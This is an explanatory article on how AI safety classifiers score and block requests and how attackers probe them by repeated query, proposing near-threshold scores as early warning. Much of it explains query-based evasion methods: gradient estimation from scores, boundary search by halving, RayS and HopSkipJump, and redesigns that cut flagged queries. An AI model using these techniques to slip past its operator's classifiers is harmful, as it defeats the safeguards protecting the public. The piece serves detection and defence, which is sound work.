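# Classifier scores below the blocking threshold as early warning of attacks on AI systems

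## What are classifier scores, thresholds and attacks by repeated query?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Companies that sell access to one usually filter its inputs and outputs, because information useful to a pharmacist, for example, could also help someone commit a poisoning. A common filter is a classifier, a second and usually smaller AI model that takes in a request or a reply and returns a number called the *score*. The higher the score, the more likely the text belongs to a category that the operator forbids. The operator also picks a cut-off, the *threshold*, and the system blocks any text that scores at or above it.

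Spam filters work in much the same way. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, traces the first demonstrated attacks on them to 2004. An attacker rewords a forbidden text, checks the result and rewords it again. Each failed attempt has a score, and some of those scores are just under the threshold. A defender who keeps the scores might recognise the repeated attempts before one succeeds.

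### One request through a guarded model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the threshold is 0.80. An input classifier gives the request a score of 0.35, so it goes on to the model. The model could still decline, since developers train models to refuse some requests, but here it answers. An output classifier gives the answer a score of 0.41, so the user receives it. If either score had been 0.80 or higher, the system would have intervened. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes the same sequence of input filter, model and output filter.

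A classifier *flags* a text when the text's score reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone tells the user. A *refusal* is a reply in which the system declines. The model can refuse a request that no classifier flagged, and a flagged request may still get an answer. For example, when a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's model Fable 5, Anthropic may pass the request to a less capable model, which answers instead. A classifier's block and the model's own refusal can look alike from outside. Anthropic's programming interface marks both as "refusal", and Anthropic tells developers to check a separate category label to see which classifier was responsible.

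Real systems arrange their classifiers in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that replaces the separate input and output filters with one classifier. This classifier judges the reply together with the request, because some replies look innocent unless you know the question. The system also places a classifier that uses little compute in front of one that uses a lot.

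That cheap classifier, a linear probe, shows where a score comes from. While a language model processes a piece of text it computes thousands of internal numbers, its activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight that it learned in training, adds up the results and a constant, and gets a raw value *z*. A standard formula then squeezes *z* into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

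A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.50, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88, and a *z* of 4 gives 0.98. The score can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, about 70% of the texts scoring 0.70 are forbidden. Without that check, the score only ranks texts from less to more suspicious.

The probe also produces a new score at every token (a word or part of a word) of the reply, so one exchange can produce a long series of scores. A single flag stops the rest of the reply. Cunningham and colleagues average *z* over 16 consecutive tokens in training and use a running average in operation, so that one odd word doesn't cut off a harmless answer. The examples below use only one score per request, from the input classifier.

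### What moving the threshold does

The scores of innocent and forbidden requests overlap, so some requests will land on the wrong side of the threshold wherever the operator sets it. For example, a novelist's question about poison can score higher than a poisoner's carefully worded one. A *true positive* is a forbidden request that the classifier flags, and a *false positive* is an innocent one that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that raise a flag or an alarm.

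The counts below are invented. They suppose 10,000 innocent requests and 100 forbidden ones.

| Threshold | Forbidden, flagged | Forbidden, missed | Innocent, flagged | False positive rate per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.70 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 400 | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 catches 35 more forbidden requests but also blocks 395 more innocent ones. The share of flags that are wrong rises from almost none to about four in five.

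The best row depends on how the operator weighs the two errors. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, sets the goal of minimizing the sum of the probability that an attack succeeds and the false positive rate. If every missed request in the table succeeded, the three sums would be about 0.40, 0.21 and 0.09, and the lowest threshold would clearly be best. But that sum gives a percentage point of missed attacks the same weight as a percentage point of blocked innocent requests, although innocent requests here outnumber attacks a hundred to one. Cunningham and colleagues instead fixed the refusal rate first, setting their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Only the top row of the table stays within a limit of that size, and it lets 40 attacks through.

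Published false positive rates vary widely. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates per query of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard, 1.6% for its own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. Rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own set of harmless prompts. A false positive rate also differs from the share of all traffic that a system flags. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of live queries, a figure that includes any real attacks it caught.

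Some operators accept many false positives on purpose. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably benign, a zone it calls the "safety margin". This margin lies on the blocked side of the threshold, so an attacker who barely gets past the classifier may get only a harmless answer.

Besides moving the threshold, which selects a different row of the table, a developer can improve the classifier, which changes the numbers in every row. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules that define forbidden content and retrained the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August these changes had cut biology-related handovers to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests.

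### The attacker outside the system

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered, often very slightly, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a guarded AI system give output that its operator wants it to withhold. A jailbreak is harder to find because it has to get past every layer at once. If a prompt fools the input classifier but the model refuses it, the prompt is an adversarial input and a failed jailbreak. Such prompts receive scores below the threshold.

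How an attacker searches depends on what the attacker can inspect. NIST calls an attack *white-box* if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. Such an attacker can calculate on a private computer which change to a text would lower its score fastest, so the defender may never receive a failed attempt. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works and can only send queries and see the responses. Gray-box attacks lie in between. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, since they require only the interface that any customer uses.

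In a *query-based attack*, a black-box attacker uses the system's answers to earlier inputs to choose the next one. Some attackers see the classifier's score, and others see only whether the system blocked the input. Both kinds have to send their queries to the defender's own machines.

Attacks by repeated query can take many attempts. According to NIST, recent black-box methods for evading a single classifier typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Breaking a complete guarded system can take far more. When Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack their final system, participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one technique that drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. An older version was vulnerable to 13 such techniques, found in 695,000 queries. These totals combine the work of many people, so they overstate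 the record of attempts that any one attacker leaves, but failures far outnumber successes. Probing also happens outside paid tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations that the company disrupted, describes persistent groups that continually test its safeguards.

### What the defender can record

A *sub-threshold score* is too low to trigger blocking. The *near-threshold band* is a range of scores that the defender chooses, around or just below the threshold. In the invented example that follows, the threshold is 0.80 and the band runs from 0.70 up to, but not including, 0.80. Three people each send eight queries.

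| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Toxicology student | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Home cook | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The input classifier blocks the attacker's first three queries and the fifth. The fourth passes, but the model refuses to answer. The sixth passes and gets a reply too vague to be useful. The seventh passes, but the output classifier blocks the reply. The eighth succeeds, but by then three failed queries (the fourth, sixth and seventh) have scored in the near-threshold band.

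The home cook, with one stray 0.72, is easy to tell from the attacker. Counting near-threshold scores does not separate the student from the attacker, since each has four. An alarm that goes off at the third such score would flag the student at query 6 and the attacker at query 7. The two do differ in their blocks and the order of their scores. The attacker's scores start far above the threshold and come down to it, with four blocks on the way, while the student's scores wander and reach the threshold only once. A rule that requires three blocks followed by two near-threshold scores would flag the attacker at query 6 and would not flag the student. However, that rule was written to fit these numbers and may do badly on real ones.

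None of the three people needs to see a score. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, when a classifier declines a request, the program that sent it receives the refusal marker, usually a policy category such as "cyber", and a short explanation. The refusal can arrive before the reply starts or partway through it. The response contains no score, but the classifier must have computed one, and the operator can store it.

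Some operators store scores, including Anthropic, which keeps safety classification scores for up to seven years when its automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules. But the scores of interest here belong largely to queries that no classifier flagged. An operator can compute those scores later if it keeps the text. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect in June 2026, the company began storing prompts and replies for 30 days from business customers of its most capable models who previously had nothing stored. Anthropic says it did this because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt.

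### The question in testable form

To test whether the scores and the order of failed attempts distinguish an attacker searching for a way past the classifier from ordinary users early enough to act, a researcher needs recorded sequences of queries from real or staged attacks and from innocent people, including many toxicology students. The researcher fixes a rule that turns a sequence of scores into an alarm, then runs it on sequences that were not used to choose the rule.

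"Early enough" means before the first successful jailbreak. A later alarm still lets the operator ban the account or fix the vulnerability, but it is no longer a warning. A natural measure is the *detection delay*, the number of attack queries made before the alarm. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. That count ends at the first harmful request the monitor denies, so the attacker in the table would count as caught with a delay of zero and still succeed at query 8. For early warning, the count has to continue until the defender concludes that a search is under way.

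A false positive rate needs a stated unit, such as queries, conversations or accounts. Brown and colleagues count the share of innocent conversations in which the monitor refuses something. The same monitor would have a much lower rate per query and a much higher one per account. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, someone who sends 100 innocent queries has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

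A case that NIST recounts suggests that a score close to the threshold may prove little by itself. A commercial detector of fraudulent web pages passed the images it was unsure about to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 of 4,600 such images, about one in 46, as altered to fool the detector.

Near-threshold scores must also add to the information the operator already has. The attacker in the table was blocked four times, so a simple count of blocks might have raised the alarm just as soon. An attacker who starts cautiously and never reaches the threshold is harder to detect. The classifier flags none of that attacker's queries, and their scores may be the only evidence of the search that it provides.

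## What does an attacker learn from a score, a verdict or a refusal?

When a guarded system rejects a request, the attacker still receives the classifier's score, a bare notice that the system blocked the request, or a refusal in words. A query-based attack is *score-based* if the attacker sees the score, and *decision-based* if the attacker sees only the verdict, flagged or not. Most measurements comparing the two come from image classifiers, which researchers were attacking in both ways years before chatbots became common.

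### How a score works as a gradient

This example uses an invented classifier with only two input features, x₁ and x₂. It computes z = 2x₁ − x₂ and converts z to a score with the same formula as the probe in the previous section, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The threshold is 0.50. The attacker's input is (1, 1), which gives z = 1 and a score of 0.731, so the classifier flags it. The attacker wants a lower score but doesn't know the formula.

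The attacker can try each feature in turn: raise it by a small amount δ and note the score, then lower it by δ and note the score again. Dividing the difference by the distance between the two trials gives the slope:

gᵢ = [s(x + δeᵢ) − s(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

Here s(x) is the score of input x, and eᵢ is a change of one unit in feature i alone. This way of estimating a slope is called the finite-difference method. The slopes for all the features form the *gradient*, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest. Estimating the gradient for two features takes four queries. The table gives the scores from these queries for a small step and a large one, in full and rounded to one decimal.

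| Query | δ = 0.01 | Rounded | δ = 0.5 | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ raised | 0.73497 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.9 |
| x₁ lowered | 0.72711 | 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| x₂ raised | 0.72909 | 0.7 | 0.622 | 0.6 |
| x₂ lowered | 0.73302 | 0.7 | 0.818 | 0.8 |
| Estimated gradient | (0.393, −0.197) | (0, 0) | (0.381, −0.195) | (0.4, −0.2) |

With the small step and the full score, the estimate matches the true gradient to three decimals. The attacker now knows to lower x₁ and raise x₂, changing x₁ twice as much. A step of length 0.5 in that direction leads to about (0.55, 1.22), where the score is 0.47 and the input passes. A step of the same length in a random direction would pass only about 15% of the time, and almost never with thousands of features.

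Every query in the table reached the threshold, so an attacker who saw only verdicts would have received the same one each time and would not have learned which changes helped. Scores are useful to an attacker because they show which failed queries came closer to passing.

Rounding hides the slope when the step is small, since all four queries return 0.7, but with the large step the rounded scores still give almost exactly the right direction, partly by luck. Rounding can move each score by up to 0.05, so each slope could be off by as much as 0.1 with δ = 0.5 and by as much as 5 with δ = 0.01. A larger step reduces this error, but it measures the average slope over a longer stretch, which may differ from the slope at the attacker's input.

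An attacker can't adjust a prompt's text in tiny increments, as they could a numerical feature. They have to swap whole words or phrases, so every step is large, but they can still compare scores in the same way.

### From half a million queries to a few hundred

At two queries per feature, estimating a gradient takes only four queries for two features, but far more for a photograph. *ZOO* (zeroth-order optimisation, 2017) applied the formula above to Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 numbers, so a single full gradient would take 536,406 queries. The attack therefore estimated slopes for only 128 numbers at a time, and it searched for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of changes, which it then enlarged to cover the photograph. It estimated at most 192,000 slopes per photograph, using up to 384,000 queries,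 and changed the network's answer for 88.9% of the photographs. Imprecise estimates are good enough for such an attack because it can often work from just the sign of each slope.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used this tolerance for error in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). Their method, natural evolution strategies, adds a random pattern of noise to the whole image and records the score, then subtracts the same pattern from the original image and records the score again. It repeats this with other random patterns, then averages the patterns, weighting each by the difference between its two scores. This gives a rough gradient with a small fraction of the queries needed to test every pixel separately.

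They ran the attack on Inception-v3 with three kinds of feedback, each time trying to make the network give a specific wrong label chosen at random.

| What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| The scores of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Without the scores, attacks needed more than 200 times as many queries. Clarifai, which sold a detector of indecent images, charged about $2.40 per thousand queries at the time. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $28 with all the scores and $6,500 with only labels.

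The attack still worked without scores because the attacker could construct a substitute. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to many copies of an image and measured how often the network gave the copies the desired label. That share rises and falls much as a score does, but each estimate of it takes many queries.

The score a service returns doesn't have to be a probability to help an attacker either, as long as it changes when the input changes. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service, which returned "confidence scores" for a handful of classes, and those scores did not add up to one.

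Later attacks worked without estimating the gradient. Square Attack, published in 2020, places a random coloured square on the image, keeps it if the score improves and removes it if not. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports that Square Attack needed about 197 queries on average against one network trained on ImageNet, the photo collection also used to train Inception-v3. Its task was easier than that of the attacks in the table because any wrong label counted as success. An attacker facing a filter has a similarly easy task, since any score below the threshold is enough. According to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), gradient estimation and this kind of random search are both still common.

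### What one verdict is worth

Information theory gives a common unit for comparing scores with verdicts. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the classifier flags a query with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A verdict gives an attacker an average of 1 bit of information if they think blocking and allowing are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if they are already 99% sure of the outcome. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values and can carry up to log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. With one decimal, the maximum is 3.5 bits. An attacker who can already roughly guess the score learns less than these maximums.

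An attacker can find the decision boundary, the set of inputs whose score equals the threshold, from one-bit verdicts alone. Suppose the attacker learns that the two-feature classifier flags (1, 1) and passes (1, 4). The boundary must cross the line between them. The midpoint, (1, 2.5), passes, so the crossing is below x₂ = 2.5. The next midpoint, (1, 1.75), is flagged, so the crossing is above 1.75. Each midpoint verdict halves the remaining interval, and after ten of them the attacker has located the crossing, at x₂ = 2, to within 0.003.

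That search gains one bit per query, the most a verdict can reveal. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the general rule that learning H bits takes at least H/ℓ queries if each answer leaks ℓ bits on average.

Once at the boundary, the attacker can also estimate the gradient's direction. From (1, 2), a small increase in x₁ or a small decrease in x₂ is flagged, and the opposite moves pass. The attacker multiplies each move by +1 if it was flagged and by −1 if it passed, then averages the results. The average points in the direction (1, −1), only 18 degrees from the true gradient's direction, (2, −1), and more moves in random directions would bring the estimate closer. From (1, 1), the same four moves would all be flagged and average to zero. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) points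 out that a label usually changes only at or near the boundary, which confines a decision-based search to that region.

In this example, the attacker needed about 14 queries to estimate the gradient's direction from verdicts. Four exact scores gave a more precise estimate and also showed how steep the gradient was.

An attacker may care less about the number of queries than the number of flags, since flags can get an account suspended. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, calculate how much information an attacker gains per flag. In a binary search for the classifier's boundary, about half the queries are flagged, so the attacker gains about two bits per flag. The attacker could instead start on the passing side and approach the boundary in steps of 0.003. The first flag then ends the search and gives the attacker about ten bits.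 This can take up to 1,000 passing queries, but a defender who counts only blocks would see a single block.

### Attacks that see only the decision

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attacker can fool a large image classifier using only the labels it returns. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and takes small random steps toward the original photograph, keeping each step only if the network still gets the image wrong. On ResNet-50, a network with 1,000 classes, the attack used about 1.2 million queries per photograph before it stopped improving, though it needed far fewer to reach a change that people would hardly notice. Its final changes were about as small as those of white-box attacks.

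The same paper reports a test on networks trained with defensive distillation, which pushes scores so extremely close to 0 or 1 that they have almost no slope. A simple gradient attack failed completely against two such networks because the flat scores hid the gradient. The Boundary Attack succeeded against both because there was still a decision boundary to follow, though on one network it needed noticeably larger changes to the input than usual.

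The Boundary Attack throws away the information in every step that ends on the wrong side. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those steps. Its attack finds the boundary by repeated halving, sends a batch of 100 or more small random moves and averages them with plus and minus signs, as in the example above. The attack needs the failed queries as measurements to find a direction. It then moves in that direction and starts again. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 1,000 queries were enough to bring about 70% of its altered images within a tight limit on the change to any pixel. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

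More recent attacks have mostly stopped estimating the gradient from averages. RayS, from 2020, changes every pixel by the same amount, some up and some down, and looks for the pattern that reaches the boundary with the smallest change. It reverses the pattern in one block of the image at a time and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. When Debenedetti and colleagues compared attacks on ResNet-50 at the same limit on the change per pixel, HopSkipJumpAttack took a median of 3,591 queries and RayS took 328.

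RayS uses many of its queries to measure the exact distance to the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) avoids much of this by comparing two patterns at the same strength. If only one fools the network, that one is better, and the attack doesn't need to locate the boundary for either.

With enough queries, these searches can recover information similar to what the score-based attacks started with. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, given enough queries, attacks like RayS approximate the signs of the true gradient. Only some of the signs have to be right. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, getting the signs of the top 20 to 30% of the gradient's components was enough for success rates above 70%.

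How many more queries an attacker now needs without seeing scores depends on the goal. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best score-based attacks need dozens of queries and decision-based ones need thousands. The figures above suggest a smaller gap when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Square Attack, which uses scores, needed about 197 queries on average, while RayS, which does not, needed a median of 328. The two tests were not identical, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is far below the factor of 200 from 2018.

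Forcing one particular wrong label is still hard without scores. The attack in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) succeeded within 5,000 queries on 81% of CIFAR-10 images and 40% of ImageNet images, compared with 52% and 36% for HopSkipJumpAttack.

Two other results from that paper show that an attack's success depends on more than feedback. The attack starts from an example image of the class it is meant to imitate. With 30 examples instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet rose from 40% to 77%, although the feedback per query was the same. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images, reduced the success rate from 81% to about 6%. A query count therefore applies to a particular combination of attacker, classifier and feedback, and it can change a lot when any one of them changes.

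Some attacks need no feedback from the target. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes attackers who train their own classifier for the same task, find an input that fools it, and send only that input to the real target. This sometimes fails, but when it works, the defender has no series of failed attempts to detect.

### What language models give back

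A service built on a language model can return much more than a label. The table lists the main kinds of feedback. The maximum information in each row is calculated from the number of possible answers, and the useful information is usually much less.

| Feedback | Most it can carry per query | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| A flag, yes or no | 1 bit | The classifier |
| A flag with one of four categories | 2.3 bits | The classifier |
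| A moderation score with two decimals | 6.7 bits | The classifier |
| The point where a 500-token reply breaks off | 9 bits | The output classifier |
| A refusal in words | No simple limit | Usually the model |
| Token probabilities | No simple limit | The model |

A *moderation score* is the output of a classifier that a company offers as a service for screening text or images. Clarifai's detector of indecent images, for example, returned the probability that an image was indecent. If an attacker wants to evade that same classifier, the score is the s(x) in the finite-difference formula. If the target uses a different, private classifier, the public score is only a stand-in for the target's score, like the output of the attacker's home-made classifier two paragraphs above.

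A flag that stops a reply partway can reveal more than one that stops it at the start. The user has seen the text up to that point, and the last words before the stop probably contributed to the flag. The stopping point is a less precise clue if the classifier averages its score over several tokens.

*Token probabilities* come from the language model itself, which at each step assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Some services return these numbers with the reply. Suppose one wording of a request gives a 98% probability that the reply opens with a refusal, and another gives 90%. The user will most likely see a refusal both times, but an attacker can tell from the probabilities that the second wording came closer to working, just as they could from a classifier's score.

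The information in a refusal's wording is harder to measure. A refusal may name the topic that caused it, offer help with part of the request, or be the same fixed sentence every time. An attacker learns nothing from the fixed sentence beyond the verdict itself. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* argues that refusals and partial answers can leak some information, but it does not measure how much.

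Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how feedback changes the number of queries an attacker needs to break a language model. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried to obtain forbidden answers, extract a model's hidden instructions, or recover text that they had made the model forget. Attacks took about a thousand queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the text of the answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen when the attacker also saw the model's full written reasoning.

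They also ran attacks that repeatedly rephrased a prompt without using the replies. These needed far more queries, and richer feedback did not help them the way it helped the adaptive attacks. This comparison is good evidence that the feedback itself reduced the number of queries the adaptive attacks needed.

Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how many bits each reply leaked about whether the attack would succeed. Across models and tasks, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries needed. They present this as a consequence of a theorem that an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I queries, where I is the number of bits leaked per query. The formula can't be right as a general lower limit. Suppose the attacker wants to learn one yes-or-no fact, both answers are equally likely, and a single reply reveals it without error. Then I is 1 bit and one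 query is enough, but the formula gives a minimum of ten for ε = 0.001. The measured query counts don't depend on the theorem and are the more useful result.

Kaneko and Baldwin stopped each attack after 2,000 queries, so their averages can't include attacks that needed more. They counted an attack as a successful jailbreak if OpenAI's moderation service put the reply in any harmful category, which is a much lower bar than requiring a detailed answer to a dangerous question. Anthropic's guarded system withstood almost every attempt in the public test described earlier. The tenfold reduction in queries may carry over to such systems better than the absolute counts.

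### Leaks about the classifier and leaks about the model

The moderation service in that study only judged the replies afterwards, so the jailbreaks just had to overcome the models' training to refuse. In a system that also has a classifier, the attacker faces two obstacles, and a reply can reveal information about either. A change of wording that lowers the classifier's score may make the model more likely to refuse, and a change that makes the model less likely to refuse may raise the score.

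If the system gives the same message whether the classifier blocks a request or the model refuses it, the attacker can't tell which one stopped the request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier blocks half of an attacker's requests, the model refuses a quarter and the remaining quarter get an answer. An attacker who sees only "answered" or "declined" gains 0.81 bits of information per query on average. An attacker who also sees which part of the system declined gains 1.5 bits. The extra 0.69 bits are especially helpful because the attacker can use them to decide what to change next. Anthropic's category label for developers gives attackers this information too.

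The two leaks also differ in how noisy they are. An input classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, so repeating a query adds no information. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a new wording makes the model refuse 60% of the time or 40%, and considers both equally likely. One reply gives only 0.03 bits of information about that question, and a reliable answer would take dozens of repetitions. Token probabilities remove most of this noise, because a single query shows roughly how likely the refusal was. That may be one reason they saved Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers so many queries.

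Whether stored scores can warn a defender depends on which obstacle the attacker is working on. An attacker who is learning about the classifier is trying to lower the score that the defender records, so progress should appear in the stored scores. If the attacker has already got past the classifier and is trying to overcome the model's refusals, the scores may stay low and hardly change. The evidence of that search is in the refusals, which the operator could also record. It could store the probability that the model assigned to refusing as well, even if it never shows that probability to users.

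## Why do an attacker's queries gather near the threshold?

A defender can use stored scores as a warning only if an attacker's failed attempts score differently from other people's requests. The main reason to expect a difference is that an attacker who sees only verdicts learns nothing from a verdict they could have predicted. To save queries, such an attacker sends inputs whose verdicts they can't predict, and as the search narrows, those inputs score closer and closer to the threshold.

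### A search by halving

Suppose a classifier flags inputs at a threshold of 0.80. An attacker has one input that scores 0.10 and passes, and another that scores 0.95 and gets flagged. The attacker can gradually change the first input into the second, and the score rises linearly with the change. The attacker sees only the verdicts and wants to find the point where they change.

At the start, the crossing could be anywhere on the line. If the attacker considers every position equally likely, the midpoint has an even chance of passing, so its verdict gives one bit of information. An input near the passing end, scoring 0.15, has a 94% chance of passing as far as the attacker knows, so its verdict gives only 0.32 bits on average. The attacker therefore queries the midpoint and keeps halving the interval that contains the crossing, as in the earlier example with two features.

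| Query | Score | Verdict | Scores between which the crossing must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | Passes | 0.525 and 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.738 | Passes | 0.738 and 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.844 | Flagged | 0.738 and 0.844 |
| 4 | 0.791 | Passes | 0.791 and 0.844 |
| 5 | 0.817 | Flagged | 0.791 and 0.817 |
| 6 | 0.804 | Flagged | 0.791 and 0.804 |
| 7 | 0.797 | Passes | 0.797 and 0.804 |

Five of the seven queries score within 0.05 of the threshold. If the attacker had picked inputs from the line at random, only about 12% would have scored that close. The classifier does not flag four of the seven, including the last, which scores closest to the threshold. An operator that keeps only flagged queries would have a record of only the other three.

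The first two queries score well below the threshold because the attacker is still unsure about most of the line. Later queries must score close to it because each verdict halves the interval that contains the crossing. Query number n can be at most 0.85/2ⁿ from the threshold, which is 0.43 for the first query and 0.027 for the fifth. From the fifth query on, every score must be within 0.05 of the threshold, wherever the operator has set it. An attacker who succeeds by luck or gives up after two or three queries leaves no cluster.

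Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) studied this kind of search mathematically in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, with a spammer testing a filter as their main example. They note that halving the interval with each query needs the fewest queries in the worst case. Narrowing an interval of length G to η this way takes log₂(G/η) queries, rounded up, which is seven for G = 0.85 and η = 0.01. They also proved that, for a broad family of classifiers, an attacker can find a nearly ideal input by exploring only the part of the boundary near the input they want to get through. Mapping the whole boundary can take vastly more queries.

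The same logic appears in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label for it. A common rule is to choose the example whose label is most uncertain. According to *A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016), with only two classes, this is the example closest to the program's current estimate of the boundary. The paper also warns that such a program can get stuck, choosing one uncertain example after another without improving. An attacker could get stuck in the same way and have to try a completely different query, which might receive any score.

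### Why good results also lie near the threshold

An attacker who can see scores learns something from every query, however far it is from the threshold, so the argument from doubtful verdicts doesn't apply to them. But they still have a reason to query near the threshold if they want to change the original input as little as possible. Nelson and colleagues assume they do, since a spammer wants the message that arrives to resemble the one they meant to send. If the score changes gradually, the passing input closest to the original lies right at the threshold, because an attacker whose input passed with room to spare could undo some of the changes and still pass. Something similar probably holds for prompts, because a vaguer request tends to get a lower score but also a less useful answer.

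Score-based attacks may leave few scores just below the threshold. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that these attacks typically start from the forbidden input and lower its score step by step, so the classifier flags every query until one passes. If the classifier is the only obstacle, the attack succeeds with that query. Failed attempts that score below the threshold come mostly from attackers who see only the classifier's verdicts, not its scores, and from those whose prompts pass the classifier but don't get a useful answer from the model.

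Aithal and Li (2022) argue in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that decision-based attacks on image classifiers need inputs near the boundary, and that score-based attacks must at least pass through that region. They tested this indirectly by adding random noise to the classifier's answers only when its confidence in its top class was low. On ImageNet, with a confidence cut-off of 0.3, the noise reduced the success rates of four score-based attacks from 96.5–100% to 0–8% and stopped the decision-based attacks completely. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary images fell by only about one percentage point.

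These results suggest that the attacks depended heavily on a small share of the answers. But with 1,000 classes, low confidence is an imperfect measure of closeness to a boundary. An image that scores 0.49 for one class and 0.48 for another is right next to a boundary, yet would have received no noise. A filter with one score and one threshold doesn't have this problem.

### When a flag costs more than a query

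Halving is the best strategy if every query costs the same. But an operator may suspend an account after a few flags, and then the attacker has to get another one. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag).

One estimate, based on Facebook's and Twitter's published rules in 2023, is that a single account could send at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as many unflagged queries as flagged ones.

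Standard attacks on images ignore this difference. In tests on ResNet-50, the classifier flagged about half of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries, 74% of RayS's and 84% of the Boundary Attack's. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to avoid flags, which reduced the number of flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Against a commercial detector of indecent images, RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If each account were limited to seven flags, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

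A defender who stores every score can see that the number of flags fell by more than half, but the number of unflagged queries rose from 53 to 232.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) report in *Rewriting the Budget* that some other redesigned attacks make a far more extreme trade, sending millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. They argue that this can leave the attacker worse off. If an account on X, formerly Twitter, survives ten flags and can post 2,400 times a day, a hundred flags use up ten accounts, but sending a million unflagged posts in one day takes about 400. Their own attacks minimize a weighted total of queries, in which the attacker chooses how much more a flagged query counts than an unflagged one.

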